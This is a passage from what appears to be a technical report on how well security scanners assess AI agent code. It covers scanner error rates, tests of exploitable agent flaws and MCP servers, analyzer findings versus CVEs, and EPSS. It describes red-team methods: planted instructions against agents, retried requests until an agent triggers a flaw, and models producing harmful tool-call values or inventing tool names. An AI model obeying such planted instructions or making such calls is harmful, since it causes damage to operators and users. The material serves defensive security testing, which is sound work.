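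Differences in definition can't explain every error. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) studied instructions that change how much control people have over an agent, such as "push without confirmation," which reduces it, and "never push without confirmation," which increases it. They tested Cisco's skill scanner and SkillSpector on 400 labelled pieces of text, running each scanner with and without its language model.

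In three of the four set-ups, 23 to 29% of the flags were on text that tightened oversight. The share was 13% for the fourth, Cisco's scanner with its language model. The published rates imply that Cisco's scanner without the model raised only about seven flags, two of them on text that tightened oversight. SkillSpector's figures are more reliable because it raised roughly 60 flags without its model and 100 with it. One of its rules flagged "do not auto-approve" as well as instructions to auto-approve.

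A scanner that looks for guards could make the reverse mistake and miss an unprotected function. For example, diplomat-agent searches for words such as "confirm", so a setting like `confirm=False` might take such a function off its list.

The results also depended heavily on what the model was asked to find. SkillSpector with its language model, GPT-5.4, found 46% of the loosening instructions, and 27% of its flags were right. When Sanko and Tian gave the same model their own definitions of loosening and tightening, it found 61%, and 71% of its flags were right. SkillSpector's makers built it to find security risks in general, so the comparison doesn't show that it does its intended job badly. But a scanner designed to look for missing approvals is a better choice for finding them.

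Agreement between two scanners is evidence that a finding is real only if both check for the same flaw. Even then it is weak evidence, especially if they use the same model or similar rules. A second scanner is therefore most useful for choosing what to read first.

### Reading a random sample

A reviewer can check a scan by reading a random sample of calls, including calls the scanner did not flag. Reading only flagged calls shows how many flags are wrong, but not how many unguarded calls the scanner missed. The reviewer also needs the operator's information about gateways and permissions, or she will miss the same guards outside the code that the scanner missed.

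For a scan of unguarded calls, sensitivity is the share of truly unguarded calls that the scanner flags. Specificity is the share of truly guarded calls that it does not flag. If *p* is the true share of unguarded calls, the scanner will report

measured rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

The first term counts the unguarded calls that the scanner catches, and the second counts the guarded calls that it flags by mistake. Solving for *p* gives

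true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Take a measured rate of 76%, as in Guarnelli's March scan, and suppose that the scanner has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.5. It then catches nearly every unguarded call but misses half of the guards. The corrected rate is

(0.76 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.26 / 0.45 ≈ 58%

If 58 of 100 calls are unguarded, the scanner flags 55 of those 58 and 21 of the 42 guarded calls, for a total of 76.

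The answer is very sensitive to the specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected rate, if 76% measured and sensitivity 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 78% |
| 0.7 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 24% |

If the specificity is below 0.24, the formula gives a negative rate. That is impossible, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong.

Correcting a scanner's raw rate can also raise it. Xiong and Zhang's published rates imply that the language-model scanner flagged about 35% of the skills they drew their sample from, VirusTotal 19% and static analysis 11%. By the reviewers' standard, about 39% deserved a flag. All three raw rates were too low, and static analysis had the lowest despite having the highest precision.

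### How much a small sample leaves open

Suppose the reviewer reads 48 random calls and finds that 20 have an adequate guard. If the scanner wrongly flagged ten of those 20, she would estimate its specificity at 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.7. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from 24% to 71%, even if she knew the sensitivity exactly.

With 200 guarded calls, the intervals would narrow to 0.43–0.57 for specificity and 50–63% for the corrected rate. But finding that many would require reading about 475 calls.

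If she is sampling from the scan she wants to correct, she can avoid the formula altogether. She could read 50 flagged calls and 50 unflagged ones. If 36 of the flagged calls (72%) and six of the unflagged ones (12%) turn out to be unguarded, the estimate is

0.76 × 0.72 + 0.24 × 0.12 ≈ 58%

with a margin of about ten percentage points either way. The calls in each group have to be a random selection. Fifty calls from one repository may also share the same helper functions and the same mistakes, so they would tell her less than 50 calls from many repositories.

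The formula is useful when the error rates come from an earlier review of similar code, but it can fail badly when the code isn't similar. VirusTotal flagged about 4,850 of the roughly 63,300 listings it covered in Xiong and Zhang's June snapshot, or just under 8%. Combining that rate with their sensitivity and specificity for VirusTotal gives a "true" rate of about minus 81%. The result is negative because a scanner with those error rates would flag at least 15% of any collection. Xiong and Zhang drew their sample from only 276 skills, those whose current version exactly matched an archived copy from March, and they say their rates apply to that pool rather than the whole registry.

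A sample in which every case has the same result also leaves a lot of uncertainty. To check their repository analysis, Holzbauer and colleagues had two researchers review a random sample of repositories with flagged skills. Eighteen were still available, and both researchers judged all of them benign. But if 15% of such repositories were malicious, a sample of 18 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The review supports the view that most flags did not indicate malice, but it is far too small to confirm a rate as low as 0.5%.

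### From 1,697 gaps to 38 triggered flaws

Reading an agent's code can show that a check is missing, but not whether anything bad happens as a result. Weng and colleagues compared the checks in 40 agents with the checks those agents needed, then tested whether the gaps led to bad outcomes. For the tests, they started with 1,697 gaps, each an expected constraint that the code did not fully meet.

They first read the code that used each model reply and excluded gaps that posed no security threat:

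- 716 gaps arose before the model replied, for example because a prompt was vague.
- For 303 gaps, another check or limit in the code dealt with the bad value.
- 137 concerned values that nothing used or that never reached security-relevant code.
- 132 could only crash a run or lower its quality.
- 84 required an unusual setting or sat in code that never runs.
- 35 dropped out for other reasons, such as a defect in a layer that all outputs share.

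For the remaining 290 gaps, the researchers traced a full path from a real entry point to a harmful effect. They called these gaps technically exploitable, although they had not yet run anything.

Next, they considered whether adding the missing check would block that path. It would block it completely for 48 gaps and partly for 66, a total of 114. The other 176 gaps lay near a dangerous path but had nothing to do with it. For example, a program may fail to check that a reply isn't empty, while the actual danger is that it runs whatever command the reply contains.

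The researchers then grouped the 114 gaps into 60 mechanisms. A mechanism is a cause that a developer could remove with one fix in one place. Suppose the shop's `issue_refund` and `close_complaint` tools both send payments through a shared function, and neither checks the amount. A reviewer would count two gaps, but one check in the shared function would close both, so they share one mechanism.

| Stage | Number | Unit |
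|---|---|---|
| Expected constraint not fully met | 1,697 | Gaps |
| Full path to a harmful effect | 290 | Gaps |
| Missing check would block or narrow the path | 114 | Gaps |
| Separate causes | 60 | Mechanisms |
| Triggered in a test | 38 | Mechanisms |

The 38 mechanisms account for 68 of the 1,697 gaps. This means 4% of the gaps led to a triggered flaw. Counted by mechanism, the figure is 63%. Dividing 38 by 1,697 to get 2% would be wrong because it divides mechanisms by gaps.

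The researchers first tested each mechanism by passing the bad value straight to the program's code, without a model, to see whether the program's default protections would stop it. For 58 of the 60 mechanisms, the bad value would have to come from a model's reply, so they also tested whether a real model would produce it. They tried up to ten differently worded inputs for each and, if one worked, repeated it five times. The model produced the value for 36 of these 58 mechanisms. The two mechanisms that needed no model reply both triggered.

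The researchers judged that a model's own mistake could set off 22 of the 60 mechanisms without an attacker. In all five runs, JARVIS, an agent that picks other AI models to carry out tasks, chose a tool that was not on its list of candidates. The model had invented names that happened to exist in the full catalogue, and the program accepted them.

Skyvern's policy engine rejected a forbidden click in every run, but the code that performs clicks never read the decision, so the rejection had no effect. A scanner that looks for guards could easily have counted the policy engine as a working guard.

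### When the model refuses

Of the 60 mechanisms, 22 never triggered. For 15 of them, the model refused to produce the harmful value or the hosting service's safety filter blocked it. Three more tests depended on the model making a mistake that it didn't make. The researchers could not complete the tests for the last four.

The result therefore depends heavily on the model. Weng and colleagues used deepseek-v4-flash in place of every agent's usual model. With the same agent code, a model that complied in all 15 cases where this one declined would have raised the total from 38 to 53 of 60. A model that never produced a bad value would have left only the two mechanisms that need no model reply. Weng and colleagues recommend reporting exploitability separately for each model.

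A model's refusal isn't a guard in the code, because the code would still have carried out the harmful action if the model had made the tool call. An operator can replace the model by changing one setting, and a provider can update it without touching the agent's repository. The refusal may also depend on how someone words the request. An amount limit in `issue_refund` works the same way regardless of the model or the wording.

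Ten refusals in a row are also limited evidence that an attack won't work. The model running OpenManus, a general-purpose agent, recognised the planted instruction in all ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, an attack that works 26% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. An attacker who can try hundreds of times could succeed with a much lower success rate per attempt.

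The model's refusals still affect risk in deployment, because the model is part of the configuration. An agent whose model refuses most harmful requests will probably have fewer incidents than the same agent with a more compliant model. But a tester should record the model's refusals separately from what the code's own checks block, so the operator knows which results to retest after changing the model.

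Weng and colleagues also wrote a patch for each of the 38 triggered mechanisms. After patching, the original tests no longer triggered any of them, and for 23 the researchers found no way around the patch. For three mechanisms, they tried the easier approach of labeling untrusted text in the prompt. The label removed the effect in one case and made no difference in another. In the third, the attack had not worked even without the label.

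### Why two other studies confirmed more

Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, confirmed a much higher share of their findings. Their scanner, SCAN-MCP, examines the tools that MCP servers offer, and produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers. Analysts reproduced the predicted effect for 124 of the 150 reports (83%) in a sample of 100 servers. By the same standard, they confirmed 27 of Semgrep's 141 findings (19%) on those servers.

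Much of the difference from the 4% of gaps in the study by Weng and colleagues comes from what counts as a report. A gap is any unmet constraint, including one that affects only quality. A SCAN-MCP report includes a proposed sequence of calls and a predicted effect, and the scanner discards many candidates before it produces a report. When Zha and colleagues switched off some of the filters, the scanner produced 519 reports on the same servers, and the analysts confirmed 168 (32%). Those filters raised precision from 32% to 83% but discarded 44 real findings.

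The analysts also called the tools directly, so no model could refuse. Unlike running a complete agent, this shows only what a server will do if it receives a certain call, not whether an agent would ever send it.

SCAN-MCP also looks for flaws that involve several tools. Two tools may each appear safe, but one can create a file or change a setting that the other then uses without checking. The analysts confirmed 19 of 20 such reports. When they used only the last tool in each sequence, the harmful effect did not occur in any of the 19 cases. A scanner that examines each tool separately would have had difficulty finding these flaws.

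The 83% precision found in the sample may not hold for the full collection of 27,123 reports, so it's unsafe to conclude that more than 22,000 of them are real. The sample had 1.5 reports per server, compared with 2.7 overall, and reports involving several tools made up 13% of the sample but 31% of the total. Zha and colleagues don't present the total as a count of real flaws. They calculated a 95% interval of 77 to 89% for the precision as if the reports were independent, but the 19 confirmed multi-tool findings came from only nine servers, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

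Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, reported 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities and confirmed all of them. Their system scanned 39,884 repositories with taint tracking to find tools that might pass untrusted input to a dangerous function. It then connected an agent to each suspect server and sent the agent requests written by a model. Sensors in the server recorded whether the input reached the dangerous function. If it didn't, the system revised the request and tried again. The confirmation rate was 100% because they counted a flaw only after the agent had called the right tool and caused a visible effect.

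The 106 confirmed flaws don't show how often the original scan was right, because the total leaves out the scan's unconfirmed alerts. Dividing 106 by 39,884 doesn't give the share of repositories that are vulnerable either, since VIPER-MCP may have missed some flaws or failed to trigger them. VIPER-MCP also keeps revising its requests until one works, so a success shows that the agent can trigger the flaw, but not how often that would happen in normal use.

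Sun and colleagues also tested VIPER-MCP on 130 servers with known vulnerabilities and report that it missed 7.7%, or ten servers. However, VIPER-MCP had originally found the vulnerabilities in 67 of the 130. If it found all 67 again, it missed ten of the other 63, or 16%.

| Study | What the researchers tested | Who called the tool | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | 60 mechanisms left after screening 1,697 gaps | Mostly an agent's own code acting on a model's reply | 38 of 60 |
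| Zha and colleagues | 150 filtered reports | Human analysts | 124 of 150 |
| Sun and colleagues | Taint-tracking alerts | An agent, with requests revised after each failure | 106, with failures left out |

The studies also differ on what counts as a flaw. Sun and colleagues exclude tools that are meant to run any command, because these are working as intended, but Zha and colleagues include such a tool among their confirmed findings.

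### Testing the refund tool

The shop can use both kinds of test on a finding that `issue_refund` has no amount limit. The tester uses a test account where no real money moves. She first calls the function directly and requests a refund larger than the order total. She then makes the same request through the complete agent, with the model the shop uses for its customers.

| Direct call | Through the agent | What the tester can conclude |
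|---|---|---|
| Refund goes through | Refund goes through | Nothing enforces the limit, and this model will request the refund |
| Refund goes through | The model declines | Nothing enforces the limit, and the shop is relying on its current model |
| Something rejects the refund | The model requests it, but something rejects it | A guard works, and the tester should find out where it is |
| Something rejects the refund | Refund goes through | The agent reaches the payment by another route |

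Stripe's cap would probably stop this refund, so the tester should repeat the direct call with an amount that Stripe accepts but the shop's rules forbid, such as the full price of an item the customer never returned.

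## Do analyzer findings predict reported vulnerabilities?

Few teams have time to try to trigger every finding, so they may use the number of findings as a rough measure of risk. Researchers have tested this measure on ordinary software for about two decades by checking whether code with more analyzer findings also has more bugs or more reported vulnerabilities. They often get the reported vulnerabilities from two public lists. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each published vulnerability an identifier, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds details such as severity.

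The results seem to contradict each other, partly because they come from studies of different questions. A count of analyzer findings can help answer one of these questions but not another.

| Question | Example | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which files in one project need attention first? | Is the shop's payment code riskier than its search code? | Developers change and test some files more than others |
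| Is one project getting safer? | Did this month's release make the support agent safer? | The scanner may have changed too |
| Which of two projects is safer? | Should the shop build on framework A or framework B? | The projects differ in size, age, purpose and popularity |

### Ranking files within a project

The strongest positive result comes from Microsoft. *Static Analysis Tools as Early Indicators of Pre-Release Defect Density* (Nagappan and Ball, 2005) compared the findings of two analyzers on Windows Server 2003 with the defects that testers found before release. It counted both per thousand lines of code so that large components would not look worse just because of their size. The two rates had a strong positive correlation, and a statistical model based on the findings sorted components into high and low quality with 82.9% accuracy.

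That accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how many components were of low quality. Calling every component good would be right 50% of the time if half were of low quality, and 80% of the time if only a fifth were. The study also covers defects of every kind, and most defects are not vulnerabilities. But the defects all date from before the release, so public attention could not have distorted the counts.

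Findings can also help locate security problems when a model combines them with other information. One such model ranked files using the number of warnings from the analyzer Klocwork, the links between files, and the number of lines added or changed. The top 20% of files in its ranking contained 90% of the "attack-prone" files, meaning those likely to have an exploitable flaw. But these figures don't show how much the warnings contributed, because recent changes can point to problem areas on their own.

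The link is much weaker in open-source Java projects. Trautsch, Herbold and Grabowski (2021), in *Are automated static analysis tools worth it?*, ran the analyzer PMD on every version of every file in 23 Apache Software Foundation projects. They traced 1,723 bugs to the changes that introduced them. To make the tracing reliable, they used only the lines of each bug fix that at least three of four people had labelled the same way in earlier work. They then compared the warning density of each file in which a bug was introduced with that of the whole project at that time.

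The files that introduced bugs had fewer warnings per line than the rest of the project. Warning density in these projects falls over time, so files that developers are still changing tend to have fewer warnings per line than files that nobody has touched for years. Only files that someone changes can introduce new bugs, so the difference doesn't mean that warnings are a good sign.

A fairer comparison is between the changes that introduced bugs and all other changes. The bug-introducing changes occurred in files with slightly more warnings, but Trautsch and colleagues call the difference negligible. The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.05 with all 314 PMD rules and 0.10 with the 49 rules that a popular build tool turns on by default. A delta of 0.10 means that a randomly chosen bug-introducing change will have a higher warning density than a randomly chosen other change about 55% of the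 time, compared with 50% by chance.

Two differences between the studies could explain why the Windows result was much stronger. First, Nagappan and Ball compared whole components, and averaging over a component removes much of the noise in individual files. Second, PMD has many rules about naming and layout, which have little to do with whether the code works. The Java results give the second explanation some support, since the smaller set of rules produced the larger effect.

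### How many known vulnerabilities analyzers miss

In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) tested whether analyzers can distinguish code with a known vulnerability from code in which developers have fixed one. They collected 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 fixed versions of C and C++ code from 1,116 projects. They ran three releases of CodeQL, three of the analyzer Infer, and one of Semgrep on this code. They counted a version as flagged if the analyzer reported at least one qualifying finding in the files the fix changed.

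| Analyzer | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 release | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2021 release | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

The newest CodeQL release reported nothing in 79% of the vulnerable versions. The other 21% overstates its detection rate, because a finding could count without concerning the known vulnerability. In HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, CodeQL flagged a check for numeric overflow. The known vulnerability involved empty Content-Length headers, and the flagged line was still there after the fix. This finding counted as a correct detection in the vulnerable version and a false alarm in the fixed one.

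Tang and colleagues also calculated AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable version has more findings than a randomly chosen fixed one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The seven results ranged from 0.495 to 0.526. Only the 2024 release of Infer did noticeably better than chance, and it still missed 90% of the vulnerable versions.

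The result shows that, for most of these tools, the number of findings is almost no help in telling whether a known vulnerability is still present. This is a demanding test, because a vulnerable version and its fix can share nearly all their code, including any unrelated warnings. Findings could still help rank files by risk, since a file with 50 warnings could be riskier than one with none.

Other tests have also found low recall. In *QLCoder* (2025), CodeQL's own queries found 20% of 130 known vulnerabilities. The paper's system, which writes a new CodeQL query for each vulnerability, succeeded for 53% of the vulnerabilities it attempted. This suggests that CodeQL often misses a flaw because nobody has written the right query, rather than because its engine can't analyze the code. Queries written for known vulnerabilities don't help with a kind of flaw that nobody has described yet.

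Ordinary bugs can be even harder to find. Trautsch and colleagues describe an experiment in which three Java analyzers together found only 27 of 594 known bugs, or 4.5%.

*An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examined the causes of 350 analyzer errors that the developers of PMD, SpotBugs and SonarQube had confirmed and corrected. In 101 cases (29%), the analyzer did not handle a language feature or a library properly. Of the 350 errors, 270 were false alarms and 80 were missed flaws. These counts don't show that false alarms are more common, because users see every false alarm but often have no way of noticing a missed flaw.

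### Following one project over time

Comparing a project with its own earlier releases removes many of the differences found between projects, such as language and purpose. In a 2012 comparison of four server programs (Sendmail, Postfix, Apache httpd and OpenSSL), changes in the number and density of findings between releases correlated moderately with changes in the rate of new CVE entries, but the absolute values correlated weakly. A rise in findings from one OpenSSL release to the next was therefore some evidence that more CVE entries would follow, but OpenSSL having more findings than Postfix would have been poor evidence that it was less secure.

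A program's age also matters, because the rate at which people found exploitable bugs generally began to fall three to five years after its first release.

A change in the number of findings can reflect real security work. In *Security of Open Source Web Applications*, Walden, Doyle and colleagues used the commercial analyzer Fortify to scan weekly versions of 14 PHP applications from 2006 to 2008. Findings in Squirrelmail, an email program, fell sharply in a single revision, in which the developers changed the entire process for handling input and added code to sanitize data.

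The number of findings can also change for reasons that have little to do with risk. In Achievo, both the amount of code and the density of findings rose when the developers merged a library into the repository. If the application already used that library, the merge only allowed the scanner to detect flaws that the application already had.

The density of findings can fall because a project grows. Across the 14 applications, density fell from 8.88 to 3.30 findings per thousand lines, while the total code grew from about 872,000 to 1,404,000 lines. If the number of findings had stayed at 7,750, this growth alone would have cut the density to 5.5. Density rose in eight of the 14 applications, even though it fell overall.

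A new version of the scanner can change scan results more than a new version of the program. In the C and C++ study, the 2021 release of CodeQL flagged 1,415 program versions, and the 2026 release flagged 4,147 in nearly the same collection. Tang and colleagues also changed how CodeQL processed the code, so the upgrade may not account for the whole difference. But a team that switched set-ups between two scans might wrongly conclude that its code had become three times as bad. Upgrades can also make findings disappear. In another experiment the paper cites, researchers ran 114 versions of CodeQL on 3,993 known vulnerabilities, and CodeQL stopped detecting 21 of them after a version change.

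The scanner may also have read less of the code without anyone noticing. The logs for about 79% of the Semgrep cases contained parser errors or timeouts, although every run reported success. To measure a trend, a team should rescan its old release with the current scanner and settings, then check the logs of both scans for skipped files.

### Comparing projects and the effect of scrutiny

Comparisons between projects are the least reliable. Across the 14 PHP applications, Walden and colleagues found no correlation between the density of Fortify's findings and the number of vulnerabilities in the NVD. The number of NVD entries did correlate with an application's popularity on a software directory (rank correlation 0.53). They suggest this is because attackers put more effort into widely used programs or because researchers prefer to study well-known ones.

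With 14 applications, a correlation has to be around 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a weak link between findings and reports. The study also compared the density of findings with the number of reports, and a large application could have had a low density of findings but many reports. A later comparison found a strong correlation between Fortify's warnings and NVD entries, so the evidence is mixed.

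Popularity matters because people report vulnerabilities where they look for them. The expected number of reports is roughly

reports = flaws × share of flaws that someone finds and reports

Suppose framework A has 40 flaws but few users, and people find 5% of its flaws in a year. Framework B has 10 flaws, but many researchers study it, and they find half. A will have two reports and B will have five, so B looks less safe even though it has fewer flaws.

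Reported vulnerabilities can be a tiny share of those in a project. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) cites the example of OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system. Researchers found 1,047 vulnerabilities in it using five detection techniques and tools, at a time when it had 11 CVE entries.

Scrutiny can hide a real link between findings and vulnerabilities, as in the example of the two frameworks, or create a false one. Popular projects are often large, so they have many findings, and their popularity brings many reports. Dividing by lines of code corrects for project size but not popularity.

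The same problem affects software for AI agents. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products that can isolate code written by agents. The engine inside one of them, libkrun, had no published CVEs, but its developers did not regularly fuzz it (test it automatically with unusual inputs), and no academic study had examined it. The paper therefore treated the zero as missing evidence and left libkrun out of its ranking by CVE history. It still ranked the other four engines on that measure, although some of them have been scrutinized more than others. One of the four, gVisor, is fuzzed continuously, which could give it more CVEs than an equally safe engine that nobody tests.

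### Why two Scorecard studies point in opposite directions

Scorecard is a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. It checks a GitHub repository for security practices, such as reviewing changes before merging them. It scores each practice from 0 to 10 and uses a weighted average as the repository's overall score. Because Scorecard looks for protective measures, it is more like a scanner that counts guards than one that counts flaws.

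In the 2022 study, packages with higher scores had more reported vulnerabilities, although Zahan and colleagues had expected fewer. Each extra point was associated with 0.5 more vulnerabilities, but the score explained only 4% of the variation between packages.

Three years later, *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) found that repositories with higher scores had fewer vulnerabilities. Several differences between the studies could explain the reversal.

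| | 2022 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,422 JavaScript and Python packages, all with at least one reported vulnerability | 146,951 JavaScript repositories, including many with none |
| What it counts | Vulnerabilities ever reported in the package itself | Vulnerabilities still open in the repository or its dependencies |
| Adjustments | None for popularity or size | Downloads, size, age, contributors and number of dependencies |
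| Higher scores went with | More vulnerabilities | Fewer vulnerabilities |

The most important difference between the studies may be what they counted. A popular, well-run library might have had 12 reported vulnerabilities in ten years, all of them fixed, while a neglected library has had one, which is still open. The well-run library would probably have the higher Scorecard score. It would look worse in the first study, which counted all reported vulnerabilities, but better in the second, which counted only open ones. Both studies could therefore be right about what they measured.

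Neither sample represents all packages. The 2022 study left out packages with no reported vulnerabilities, so it could not show whether good practices help prevent a first one. Its packages were also very popular, averaging 72 million downloads, so many people had reason to examine them.

The size of the 2025 result is also less clear than its direction. Zahan and Williams interpret their model's coefficient of −1.4 as 1.4 fewer open vulnerabilities for each extra point, but models of this type normally use a logarithmic scale, on which −1.4 would mean about 75% fewer (e^−1.4 ≈ 0.25).

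The result may also be partly circular, because Scorecard's overall score appears to include a check that counts open vulnerabilities. In nearly three quarters of the repositories, Scorecard could not properly assess several of the other practices. If it left those practices out of the average, the vulnerability check would carry about 13% of the weight (7.5 of 57.5 points). Ten open vulnerabilities instead of none would then lower the overall score by 1.3 points, which is a lot when 90% of repositories scored 3.6 or less.

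The analysis of individual practices seems to avoid this circularity because it uses the other checks separately. Active maintenance, branch protection (rules about who can change the main code) and pinning dependencies to specific versions were all associated with fewer open vulnerabilities, but code review was associated with more. Zahan and Williams suggest that review helps people find vulnerabilities, which would again make a careful project look worse.

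The study also examined how quickly projects replaced vulnerable dependencies, and its two methods gave opposite results. A regression linked higher scores to faster updates, but among matched repositories with similar characteristics, those with higher scores took about 75 days longer to update. Security practices might slow down small projects with few people to do the work, but the study used data from a single point in time, so it can't show whether the practices caused the delay.

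### What 246 analyzer papers report

Hermann and colleagues reviewed papers published through 2024 on 246 security analyzers. Only 11.8% of the papers claim to have found an exploitable vulnerability, and 18.3% report a vulnerability that the scanned software's developers had confirmed or that had received a CVE number.

The survey shows that a buyer can rarely learn from the original paper whether an analyzer's findings matter. It doesn't show that 88% of analyzers find only harmless flaws, because its figures are shares of papers rather than of findings, and many of the other papers may not have tested whether their findings were exploitable.

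The tests in these papers are also often small. Among benchmarks made of whole projects, the most common size was five to nine projects, although 36 benchmarks had more than 1,000. Authors assembled nearly half of all benchmarks themselves, often choosing programs they already knew. Only 43 papers report precision and 39 report recall, because calculating these requires knowing which flaws the code contains. In 147 papers, the authors discuss no limitations.

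The benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built for Agent Audit has similar weaknesses. The scanner's recall of 95% is impressive, but with only 42 flaws in the benchmark, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from about 84 to 99%. The benchmark may also contain mainly the kinds of flaw that Zhang and colleagues designed the scanner to find. CodeQL's 20% was measured on vulnerabilities that other people had discovered in real programs, and an agent scanner might also do much worse on a collection like that.

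### Which lessons apply to agents

The number of vulnerabilities reported in an agent almost certainly depends on how closely people have examined it. OpenClaw has a large public following and several research groups have scanned its skills, while a private support agent may never have had an outside reviewer. A longer list of reported vulnerabilities would therefore be weak evidence that OpenClaw is more dangerous than the private agent. Most agent projects are also young, so people have had little time to find their flaws.

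Recall is probably low for agent code too, and may be even lower. Analyzers often fail on libraries they don't handle properly, and agent frameworks are new and change quickly. Hermann and colleagues also found 21 papers that list dynamic language features, such as code generated at runtime, as a limitation of their analyzer. Agents use these features heavily when they load tools from a server or run code that a model has just written.

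Counts of missing guards may not rank agent code the way analyzer findings ranked Windows components. A finding can predict defects because it is a defect itself, or because it is a sign of hurried work in code that has other defects too. A missing guard may not be a sign of hurried work, because a careful team might have put all its checks in a gateway. This matters less within a project whose tools all share a gateway, so the counts may still be better for ranking files within a project than for comparing projects.

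Agents differ from ordinary web applications mainly in that a model's choice helps decide which code runs. An attacker who finds the right request to a web application can usually send it again and get the same result. An attack on an agent also depends on the model making the harmful call, which it often refused to do in the tests by Weng and colleagues. A study that linked scan findings to harm across many agents would therefore have to record which model each one used. Otherwise, differences between models could hide a real effect of the code or be mistaken for one. A study that followed a single agent over time would have to keep the scanner fixed, and either keep the model fixed or test the old and new models on the same code.

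Flaws in unused code can also become important when a model chooses which functions to call. For example, a flaw in a web application's old refund function will rarely matter if no page calls that function. But if a developer registers the function as a tool, the model may call it at any time, even without an attacker, and in an order the developer never expected.

Vulnerability databases record only some of the resulting harm. They list software flaws, whether or not anyone attacks them. If the shop's model misreads a complaint and refunds the wrong order, probably nobody will file a CVE. If the provider then updates the model to reduce such mistakes, the shop's repository will contain no fix for researchers to collect. A scanner could therefore predict an agent's CVE entries well and still miss much of its deployed risk.

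## From a reported vulnerability to an actual attack

Most vulnerabilities with a CVE entry never lead to a known attack. An attacker needs a working exploit (code or a procedure that triggers the flaw) and a reachable system that runs the affected version. The attacker must also expect to gain more from this target than from an easier one. Suppose researchers report that the administration page of the shop's agent framework lets strangers run code. The CVE entry and its severity score are the same for a shop that has put the page on the internet and for one that has switched it off.

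### Predicting attempted attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given CVE within the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version. The evidence of exploitation came from sensors run by four security organisations. Most sensors detect known attack patterns, and some are honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attackers. An attempt counts even if it fails or the target never had the flaw, so EPSS does not estimate how many parties will suffer a loss.

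The model has 1,477 inputs for each CVE, none of which comes from the program's source code. More than 1,000 of them identify the vendor, which partly indicates how many people use the product. Others cover the type of weakness, words in the published description, the vulnerability's age, mentions on social media, and whether anyone has published exploit code.

To test the model, Jacobs and colleagues scored every CVE as of 1 December 2022 and compared the scores with the exploitation attempts that sensors recorded over the next 30 days. A team that fixed every CVE that scored at least 0.36 would have fixed 3.5% of all CVEs. Sensors recorded attempts against 78.5% of the CVEs in that group (precision), and the group included 67.8% of all CVEs with attempts (recall). The usual alternative is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. At its best threshold,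 CVSS had a precision of 6.5% and a recall of 32.3%.

The fifth version of EPSS, released on 15 June 2026, scored 0.633 on a measure of ranking accuracy where a perfect model gets 1 and random guesses get about 0.025, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. The fourth version scored 0.514 on the same data. Empirical Security helps build EPSS and sells support for it, so this is a developer's test of its own product. The third version scored 0.779 on what appears to be the same measure, but it had fewer kinds of attack to predict, so the lower scores since then don't mean EPSS has become worse. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* explains that the fourth version began to count attacks detected by malware and endpoint monitoring.

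Each CVE also has a percentile, which CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* distinguishes from the score. A CVE in the 90th percentile outranks 90% of the others but can still have a low probability of exploitation, because most CVEs have very low scores.

### What features of the code add

Jacobs and colleagues tested some properties of the flaw that a scanner might recognise in code. About 4% of all CVEs had recorded exploitation attempts in December 2022, so CVEs with a useful feature should have a much higher rate. The study did not test measurements of source code, such as its complexity or the number of analyzer warnings, so its results can't show how much these would improve a prediction.

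| Feature | Share of all CVEs | Share of CVEs with attempts that it covers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker needs no account on the target | 70% | 88% | 5% |
| The flaw allows code execution | 17% | 48% | 11% |
| An exploit is in Metasploit, a public attack toolkit | 1% | 15% | 61% |
| EPSS score of at least 0.36 | 3.5% | 68% | 79% |

Knowing that a flaw allows code execution raises the probability of an attempted attack from about 4% to 11%, while knowing that Metasploit includes an exploit for it raises the probability to 61%. The type of flaw still helps the full model predict attempts. The most influential single input was the number of references in the CVE record, followed by "remote attackers" and "code execution", and the strongest group of inputs was published exploit code.

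The first row also shows why a profile of exploited vulnerabilities can mislead. Rapid7 (2026) reports that 62% of the vulnerabilities attackers exploited in the second quarter of 2026 required no user action. That figure would help predict exploitation only if a much smaller share of unexploited vulnerabilities also required no user action.

EPSS cannot score a scan finding that has no CVE. Its first version was a simple formula that a company could run in a spreadsheet, even on an undisclosed flaw. Jacobs and colleagues gave that up in the second version to use more data and improve accuracy.

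### The US catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities

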